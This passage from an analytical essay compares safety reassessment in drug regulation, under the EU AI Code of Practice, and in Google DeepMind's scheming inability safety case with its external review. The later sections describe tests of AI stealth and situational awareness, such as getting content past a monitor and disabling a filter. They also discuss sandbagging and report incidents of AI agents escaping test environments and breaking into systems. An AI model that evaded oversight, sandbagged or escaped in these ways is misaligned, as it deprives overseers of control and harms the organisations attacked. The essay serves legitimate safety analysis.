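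Misdiagnoses were quite possible because most of the trials had no central panel to check heart attacks, and the two researchers did not have the definitions the trials had used. They acknowledged these weaknesses and warned that small changes in classification could alter the result.

The result also depended on the statistical method. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 15, nobody had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21, all the events were in one group. An ordinary odds ratio for such a trial is zero, infinite or undefined, so analysts have to leave the trial out, add a small artificial number to its counts or use a method that can handle zeros. The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant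 under some other corrections.

Although the evidence was fragile, GSK and the FDA found much the same increase in their own meta-analyses. These drew heavily on the same trials, so they added less independent support than the number of analyses suggests. *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis that added early results from RECORD, reports that the odds ratio for heart attack fell only to 1.35 and stayed significant, while the one for cardiovascular death dropped to 1.08. The added data therefore weakened the warning about deaths more than the warning about heart attacks.

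### Reopened but left on sale

At a public meeting called by the FDA in July 2007, outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. Yet only one of the 23 voted against keeping it on the market, Pink Sheet (2010) reports. Most of them evidently thought the new evidence justified reconsidering the drug but not withdrawing it.

FDA staff disagreed more sharply. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs after approval, wanted rosiglitazone withdrawn because it judged the possible harm serious enough to act on despite the uncertainty. The Office of New Drugs, which handles approvals, wanted a stronger warning and a new trial. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, kept the drug on sale. In November 2007 the FDA added the risk to the label's boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning. It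 also ordered GSK to run TIDE, a trial comparing rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, the only similar drug on the US market.

Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that rosiglitazone would have left the US market in 2007 if the surveillance office could have decided alone. They cite a proposal to separate drug approval from later safety monitoring, so that the people who approved a drug do not also judge whether approving it was a mistake.

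The EMA also left the drug on sale that autumn. Around the same time, it dropped its ban on combining rosiglitazone with insulin, while the FDA was advising doctors against the combination.

### RECORD and the cases nobody saw

The RECORD trial, which was meant to settle the matter, randomly assigned 4,447 patients to take either rosiglitazone with one standard diabetes drug or two standard drugs together. After an average of 5.5 years, the two groups had almost the same rate of cardiovascular death or hospital admission, with a hazard ratio of 0.99, according to the review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63, so the results were consistent with either a 43 per cent increase in risk or no increase.

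The trial was also open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. A panel of specialists who did not know this judged the reported events, a step called adjudication. But the panel would not see a case if, for example, a doctor who trusted rosiglitazone put a patient's chest pain down to indigestion and never reported it.

Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, said the agency would have rejected RECORD's design if it had seen the plan beforehand. According to MDedge, Woodcock told reporters in 2010 that "we can't rely on those results".

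### Two regulators in September 2010

Two studies published on 28 June 2010 prompted both regulators to review rosiglitazone's safety again. One was an updated meta-analysis by Nissen and Wolski, and the other compared older Americans on rosiglitazone with similar patients on pioglitazone. The EMA had concluded that March that the drug's authorisation should be renewed, but in July it opened a new review and, in the meantime, reminded doctors to follow the existing restrictions strictly.

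The FDA's advisers met again the same month. Twelve voted to withdraw the drug, ten to limit access and strengthen the warnings, seven to change only the label, and three to change nothing. Both agencies announced their decisions on 23 September.

The FDA kept rosiglitazone on sale but restricted it. New patients could get it only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they and their doctors had decided against pioglitazone for medical reasons. Existing patients could continue if they seemed to benefit and acknowledged the risk. About 600,000 Americans were taking it at the time, according to The Hospitalist.

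In *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone*, Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg (2010) defended this decision on behalf of the FDA's leadership. They argued that a label change was too weak because doctors do not always read new warnings. They also argued that full withdrawal would take the drug from patients who could not use pioglitazone, which was under investigation for a possible link to bladder cancer.

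The European Medicines Agency (2010) concluded that rosiglitazone's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and recommended suspending it. European doctors were already supposed to avoid it in patients with heart failure or poor blood supply to the heart, and the agency's committee could not identify any further measure that would reduce the risk. It also had a study suggesting that doctors often ignored these restrictions.

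Margaret Hamburg, the head of the FDA, said that the agencies had reached similar conclusions about safety and acted differently because they had different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest answer that the FDA must have believed the drug did more good than harm for some group of patients, whereas the EMA could not identify one. Hamburg's explanation has some merit, because the FDA could make doctors document each patient's eligibility and the EMA had reason to doubt that written advice worked. But the agencies did disagree on whether any patients should take the drug.

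Pouwels and van Grootheest also argue that the risk was about as uncertain in 2010 as in 2007. In 2007, they say, both agencies could wait for RECORD, but by 2010 they had no reason left to wait. Woodcock's memo on the decision supports this reading. She called the evidence of risk "not robust or consistent", but acted because there were several signs of danger "without reliable evidence that refutes them", as Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* reported. The FDA had left the drug on sale in 2007 because there was no proof that it was dangerous, but in 2010 it in effect expected evidence that the drug was safe.

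### What it takes to withdraw a drug

American law allows for that change. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company must show that a drug is safe before the FDA approves it. The FDA must withdraw approval, after offering the company a hearing, if experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe in its approved use, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer *shown to be safe*. The second ground is easier to establish because well-founded doubt can be enough. The law has separate grounds for drugs that turn out not to work and for applications containing false statements.

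In *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (1974), a case about a hormone for fattening livestock, the D.C. Circuit explained that under very similar wording, the FDA must first produce the new evidence and say what it shows. The company must then show that the drug is safe. The NRC requires more than this of someone who wants to reopen a reactor licensing record.

A drug normally stays on sale until the withdrawal process ends. However, the US health secretary can suspend its approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health, then give the company an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA. Joseph Califano used the power in 1977 against phenformin, another diabetes drug, which could cause a deadly build-up of lactic acid. The power would have been hard to use against rosiglitazone because the FDA's leaders described the evidence as "not definitive".

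Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of conditions meant to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It used this power for the 2010 restrictions. The European Commission asked the EMA to review rosiglitazone under Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004, and the EMA sent its recommendation to the Commission for a binding decision.

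| Stage | Who has to show what | The drug meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| US approval | The company shows that the drug is safe and works | Not on sale |
| US restrictions (REMS) | The FDA finds that conditions are needed to keep benefits above risks | On sale under conditions |
| US withdrawal for safety | The FDA produces new evidence, then the company shows safety | Usually on sale until the decision |
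| US imminent hazard | The health secretary finds an imminent hazard | Off the market before the hearing |
| EU suspension | The EMA finds that benefits no longer outweigh risks | Off the market once the Commission decides |
| Lifting the EU suspension | The company identifies patients who would benefit on balance | Still off the market |

### Judging the old cases again

The FDA stopped the TIDE trial when it restricted rosiglitazone. Researchers would have had to tell volunteers that rosiglitazone might be worse for their hearts than the alternative, and that they would probably not be given rosiglitazone outside the trial. The FDA decided that the likely benefit to public health no longer justified asking them to take part. This was a reasonable judgement about the volunteers, but it also ended the trial most likely to show whether the restrictions were necessary.

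The FDA instead ordered GSK to pay for an independent review of RECORD's existing data, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. A computer program searched the trial database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, including complaints that the original panel had never received. Staff then read the paper records for cases the program had missed. GSK removed any mention of which drug a patient had taken, and Duke staff checked the files before passing them on. Two doctors separately judged each suspected event, and a committee of at least three settled disagreements.

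The search produced 2,911 suspected events, of which Duke's doctors judged 2,210 after discarding duplicates and false leads. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) compared the new findings with the original ones.

| Outcome | Original hazard ratio (95% interval) | Duke's hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
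| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |

The results were nearly identical, even though the two panels disagreed about the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged. Most of the disagreement arose because Duke recorded a cause as unknown when the file contained little information, and the trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. Since this affected both groups of patients, it barely changed the comparison between them.

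Duke's review was good evidence that the original panel had not mishandled the cases in the database, but it was much less able to find events that local doctors had never reported. Many trial sites had disbanded their research teams, and the search added only 328 patient-years of follow-up to about 25,500. Duke's doctors also found that 35 per cent of the events had too little information for a confident decision.

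RECORD was also too small to settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack. Mahaffey and colleagues say that its results could not rule out an increase of roughly 60 per cent. Even if the 43 per cent increase that Nissen and Wolski reported was real, a trial in which only 128 patients had heart attacks would have had about an even chance of detecting it. Re-adjudication, which can correct bad judgements about the cases on file, cannot add the cases that a larger trial would have recorded.

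### Cleared after the market had gone

FDA reviewers mostly endorsed Duke's work before a third advisory meeting in June 2013. One wrote that "no stone was left unturned", but added that RECORD's design meant it could never give a definitive answer, according to CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013). Marciniak still considered the data completely unreliable and attacked Duke for taking money from industry. A colleague noted that Marciniak had apparently removed the drug names from files himself before judging them, so his own review was not blind either.

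Nissen complained that the FDA had chosen the panel to "whitewash" its role in the affair. Sixteen of the 33 advisers from 2010 did not return, and by CardioExchange's rough count most of them had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. That is weak evidence of biased selection, because two thirds of the whole 2010 panel had voted that way.

The panel recommended changing the restrictions, and on 25 November 2013 the FDA removed the limits on prescribing. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reported that the agency's concern was "considerably reduced" and that the agency said RECORD did not confirm the 2007 signal. On 16 December 2015 the FDA ended the remaining programme, which consisted mainly of training for doctors, after finding no important new safety information (FDA, 2015).

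The FDA's wording was careful, and calling rosiglitazone "vindicated" would be too strong. The agency's updated meta-analysis in 2013 still suggested some extra risk, and its reviewers saw hints that pioglitazone was safer. But RECORD was reassuring about deaths and about cardiovascular events as a whole. In 2008 the FDA had proposed that, for new diabetes drugs, the upper end of the confidence interval for major cardiovascular events must be below 1.3 after approval. Duke's upper end was 1.17, which would have met that limit if the FDA had been willing to trust an open-label trial.

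The FDA's decision had no legal force in Europe. To have the suspension lifted there, GSK had to present convincing data identifying a group of patients in whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Duke's review compared everyone in the trial and did not look for such a group, so it did not directly address the EMA's condition.

In the United States, prescriptions had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012. The restrictions contributed to the fall, but doctors had also read years of alarming news about the drug and could prescribe pioglitazone instead. Lifting the restrictions did not remove doctors' reluctance to prescribe rosiglitazone, and AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot* summed up the reaction in its title. GSK welcomed the FDA's decision but did not say whether it would market the drug again.

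Leaving the drug unrestricted could also have done harm. Patients in RECORD's comparison group had about 0.5 heart attacks per 100 patient-years. If rosiglitazone raised that rate by 43 per cent, the 600,000 Americans taking it in 2010 would have had roughly 1,300 extra heart attacks a year. If it had no effect, the restrictions cost GSK most of the drug's market and made some patients give up a drug that suited them. The FDA had to choose without knowing which was true, and after it stopped TIDE, neither the agency nor GSK had a good way to find out.

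## The EU Code of Practice: a written duty to update a frontier model's safety justification

Two outside researchers warned about rosiglitazone, using trial results that GSK had to post online. A frontier AI developer that has signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must look for such evidence itself. Before releasing a model, it has to tell a regulator why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning. If it later has good grounds to think the reasoning has been undermined, it must assess the model again.

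### Whom the Code binds

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most advanced. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

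The Act is vague about how to do all this, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to fill in the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

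Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but the law firm Crowell points out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

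### The acceptance decision

Each signatory writes a company-wide Safety and Security Framework saying how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory normally defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. For the water-utility model, one tier might be being able to find known weaknesses in a network, and the next might be being able to write code that takes over the pump controllers.

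The developer then judges each risk, and the overall risk, with a safety margin. The margin allows for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the tests, that the tests understated its abilities (for example through poor elicitation), or that safeguards fail because someone bypasses them or switches them off. It has to be "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum size. At Hunterston B, by contrast, the gap between 350 and 700 cracked bricks was public.

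Measure 4.2 allows the developer to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for developers to adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. CSET argues that it stops them from doing so, but a developer may still rewrite its Framework without permission from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The developer has to record how and why it changed the Framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally.

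### Stating what would undermine the case

For each model, the developer also prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer made its decision.

The second item is in effect a list of foreseeable defeaters. For the water-utility model, the developer might include a test in which the model writes working controller code, or a decision to let customers train the model further. Such a list makes it harder to explain away a bad result later, because the developer has already agreed that the result would matter.

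How much this helps depends on how the conditions are worded. Someone can check whether "the model completes more than two of forty attempts", but people could easily disagree about whether "the model becomes significantly more capable". Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers to be measurable, but Measure 7.2 does not require the same of these conditions.

Outsiders may not know which conditions the developer has said would invalidate its safety case. The AI Office receives the whole report, but the developer must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk. The summary must cover the assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. A researcher could therefore find evidence that meets one of the conditions and not realise it.

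### The duty to update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety justification has been "materially undermined". The measure lists five examples of such grounds.

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the resources available to it have changed materially, or will do so. Further training, new tools and more inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer a request) are all examples.
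3. People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems.
4. A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
5. Something else suggests that the assessment is materially inaccurate. The original tests may no longer reflect real use, for instance, or researchers may have developed much better ones.

The threshold is much lower than the NRC's test for reopening a licensing record. The developer has to act on reasonable grounds for doubt and keeps the burden of justifying the model. The fourth ground also covers other companies' models if they are similar enough. Under the fifth, a better test method can trigger the duty, even without a new fact about the model.

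To update the report, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse the parts that are still sound. It must also add a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. If an inability argument fails and the developer relies on a filter instead, the changelog should record the switch.

Developers have to look for these grounds by monitoring the model after release. They must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already accepted. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

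The Code also sets a scheduled review. A developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and available resources have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified.

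Under the first exception, a developer can skip the scheduled review of an unchanged model even if attackers have found better ways to use it. The developer would then have to notice the attackers' progress and act under the fifth ground. British nuclear operators have no such exception for their ten-yearly reviews. But a six-month cycle takes far more staff time than a ten-year one, so there is a reasonable case for skipping reviews that would only repeat the last.

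The deadlines depend on what prompts the report.

| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model goes on the market | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| The justification is materially undermined | Reassess the risks and update the report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" of learning the grounds |
| A deliberate change to the model triggers the update | The same | Before the change goes on the market |
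| The developer approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach involves the model | Send an initial incident report | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |

Under Measure 7.7, a developer may delay a new or updated report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must supply an interim version that includes the justification and the conditions that would undermine it.

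### A new tool and more computation

Suppose the water-utility model is already on sale. In this version of the example, it wrote working controller code in 2 per cent of its attempts at the replica network, and the developer accepted that risk. The developer now wants to add a tool that lets the model run its code and correct errors. It also plans to increase inference compute tenfold, so the model can make ten attempts at each request instead of one. The next risk tier begins when the model succeeds on 25 per cent of requests.

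With the tool, the success rate rises to 5 per cent per attempt. If the attempts are independent and the model can identify which one worked, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent.

| Success rate per request | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 2% | 18% |
| With the tool | 5% | 40% |

Neither change reaches the tier by itself, but together they pass it easily. A developer that tested them separately could approve both without seeing their combined effect. It could also miss that effect if it released them a month apart and compared each version only with the previous one, much as NASA judged each eroded O-ring against the last. It is safer to compare each new version with the one that the accepted justification covers.

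The second ground applies directly, since the Code lists both new tools and more inference compute. The first would also apply if the developer had named either change in its original report. The fifth probably applies, because tests run without the tool don't reliably measure what the model can do with it. The third would apply if customers began using the model for materially different work, and the fourth only if there had been an incident or a near miss.

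Because the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the new version. The old version can stay on sale, since nothing about it has changed. Unlike ONR at Hunterston, the AI Office does not have to approve the update and may receive it after the release.

Under the Code, evaluators should test a model with the tools it is likely to have when people use it. If the developer's original tests had included the new tool and ten attempts per request, and the risks had still been acceptable, the change would not undermine the justification, and the developer might not need to update it.

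If a customer builds and publishes the same tool, the ability may be just as dangerous, but the developer has not changed its model. The developer may have grounds to update its safety justification, but it does not have to finish the update before the new ability reaches the public.

### What counts as material, and how long is reasonable

The developer is the first to judge whether its justification has been *materially* undermined, and has an obvious interest in deciding that it has not. Still, an outsider can apply the "reasonable grounds" standard. The AI Office can ask what the developer knew at the time and reject its conclusion.

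The Code gives some guidance on who inside the company should manage risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets. It distinguishes between overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole arrangement is adequate. One way to comply is to assign monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive would be a sensible choice to decide when a justification needs review, but the Code does not assign them the decision.

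The Code sets no fixed length for a "reasonable amount of time" either. Elsewhere, it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most model evaluations, so a full reassessment with new tests could easily take a month. For the developer's most capable models, the scheduled update would usually limit the delay to six months. Six months is a long time to leave a serious doubt unresolved, especially as the same developer has only five days to report a major cybersecurity breach.

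The Code is least clear about what happens to the model during the review. Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. On one reading, that determination stands until the developer replaces it, so the model can stay on sale. On another, a developer with good reason to doubt its justification can no longer claim to have made that determination and must restrict the model at once.

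The first reading suits a scheduled update, when nobody has found anything wrong. It also explains why developers are allowed a reasonable time to update, which would be strange if every update meant stopping the service. But it is much less convincing when, for example, a tester has just shown that the model can do what the developer's inability argument ruled out. The words "as necessary" in Measure 4.2 allow a middle course, in which the interim measure depends on how serious the doubt is. In practice, the developer chooses that measure unless the Commission intervenes.

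### The Commission's questions in 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release.

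In the autumn the Commission turned to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

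Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. She told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This exposes a weakness in Measure 7.6, because the time allowed for an update starts only when the developer becomes aware of the grounds for it. If a developer monitors its agents poorly, that period may never start.

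Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This dispute may matter less for a signatory's released models, because an incident with an unreleased model is one of the listed grounds for updating the safety justification if a similar model is already on sale. The developer would have to consider whether the released model might behave the same way, whether or not the Act covers the test itself.

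Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office also discusses the Code with its signatories in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how data on real-world use could support developers' risk assessments. Such data could help developers notice the changes in use that Measure 7.6 covers.

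The same meeting covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some developers' frameworks, which let a developer consider going further than it otherwise would if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Without those limits, a developer could reopen its safety case, find more danger than it had expected, and keep selling the model because a competitor's was no safer.

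### The developers' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had rules for reassessing their models when the Code appeared in July 2025. The versions then in force used different triggers.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had one. A model met this test if there had been at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts both the computation used in training and improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

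OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 focused more on how people could use the model. It covered significant changes in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major new features, if they meant the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind would update a model's safety case after release through red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) and revised analyses of possible threats.

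The water-utility model's new tool would probably have counted as a major new feature under OpenAI's policy. Under Anthropic's numerical test, the tool might not have required a comprehensive assessment until six months of improvements had accumulated, though the company could have chosen to run one sooner. Google DeepMind's rule could have covered the tool if red-teaming had revealed the danger, but it set no deadline for the update.

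Measure 7.6 covers more than any of these clauses because it includes incidents at other companies and advances in testing. It is also harder to abandon than a company's own policy, which companies often revise. A developer that removes a trigger from its policy must still meet its commitments under the Code while it remains a signatory. Anthropic's fourfold test did have one advantage over the word "materially", because two people with the same measurements should reach the same answer.

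### Dynamic safety cases

A written duty to update depends on someone noticing that an update is due. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed automating part of this work. They adapted the idea from self-driving cars, whose software and surroundings also change after approval.

Their system would combine checkable safety arguments with safety performance indicators. Checkable safety arguments link each part of a safety case to information about the system, so that software can detect when the two no longer match. Safety performance indicators are measurements tied to particular claims, each with a threshold that signals a possible problem. Cârlan and colleagues applied both methods to a template safety case for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They called the revision process semi-automated because software would flag the parts of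 the argument that needed attention and people would decide what to do.

For the water-utility model, an indicator could be the number of successes in forty automated attempts each week. Suppose the developer accepted the model at a success rate of 2 per cent and wants to know whether later training raises the rate to 5 per cent. The choice of threshold then matters a great deal.

| Successes in a week that raise an alarm | Chance of a weekly alarm if the rate is still 2% | Chance of a weekly alarm if the rate is 5% |
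|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 19% | 60% |
| Four or more | 0.8% | 14% |

With the lower threshold, the developer would usually detect the change within two weeks but would have about ten false alarms a year, and staff might soon learn to ignore them. With the higher threshold, it would have a false alarm about once every two years but would take seven weeks on average to detect the change. Running more attempts each week would reduce both false alarms and delays, but would cost more.

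The Code includes some of the same elements in written form. Developers must list conditions that would undermine their justification and run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at set trigger points. These can be based on elapsed time, new tools or the amount of inference compute. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has since turned the Code's requirements into a template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which includes a section on updating model reports. Both documents describe procedures, but a developer still has to build the monitoring and link it to the claims in its safety case.

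An automated indicator can only detect the kinds of change it measures. The weekly test would miss attackers who had started buying controller code and using the model only to get into the network. It could also miss a real improvement if the model recognised the test and deliberately failed. To catch dangers like these, developers still need incident reports and outside testers who are free to look for problems nobody thought to measure.

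## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case: review by outsiders with no power to decide

Monitoring can detect changes in a model, but a safety case can also fail because its reasoning was weak from the start. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable model. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outsiders examined the argument and published their criticisms in April 2026. They had no authority over the model, and the company did not have to answer them.

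### Two abilities and sixteen tests

The safety case is an inability argument with two steps.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions) would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment.
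2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows, and the developer does not have to prove the harder claim that the model has no bad aims. For the first step, Phuong and colleagues considered three routes to harm: sabotaging code, research and people's decisions. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They relied on expert consensus for the claim that the model would also need situational awareness.

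The second step relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, but it must not get caught. In a typical awareness test, the model has to write an angry email while a filter blocks swear words. It succeeds only if it notices the filter and switches it off in its own settings.

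The company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives results from 50 attempts at each test. The model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best awareness result was 42 per cent, on a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth tests, but scored about 44 and 35 per cent on the other two, similar to humans. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not competent enough at either awareness or stealth to threaten human control.

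A scheming model would need both abilities, so the argument can still hold if the tests are wrong about one of them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has each ability despite the test results, and the two errors are independent, the chance that it has both is 1 per cent. But the same problem could affect both sets of tests. The model might recognise the tests and fail deliberately, which is called sandbagging, or the testers might have given it poor tools. The chance that it has both abilities could then be close to 10 per cent.

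### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield had helped to develop. It divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters at every step, and the case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

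All six reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's interest in finding it safe. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion.

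Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The published review reports no comments from the company. The reviewers write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending much of their time constructing it themselves.

The reviewers first had to work out what the company was claiming. The case did not define severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The company described the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it.

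The reviewers could not tell whether the case had supported any decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a short public summary of the model, cited the case. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes the company's capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels. The reviewers still judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which are stricter than those for a research proposal. Some of their objections also concern the rules of their own method, such as its advice against either-or arguments.

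The reviewers' objections to the tests are more serious. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Most tests covered a single session, so they could miss awareness that an agent built up through stored notes or repeated use. The reviewers found that only two of the stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitor.

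They rated the results as moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on the abilities these tests measured, but only weak evidence that it would lack stealth and awareness in real use. The distinction is fair because an agent whose instructions describe its surroundings does not have to discover them, and a series of harmless-looking steps may require less stealth than one obviously suspicious act.

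The number of attempts also limits what the tests can show. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all 50 attempts about one time in thirteen, so 50 failures cannot rule out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence. The reviewers note that in systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Google DeepMind does not need such a low rate on each of its tests, because passing one is much less serious than causing severe harm. But it needs an argument connecting the test results to the chance of harm, and the reviewers found that connection weak.

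They praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

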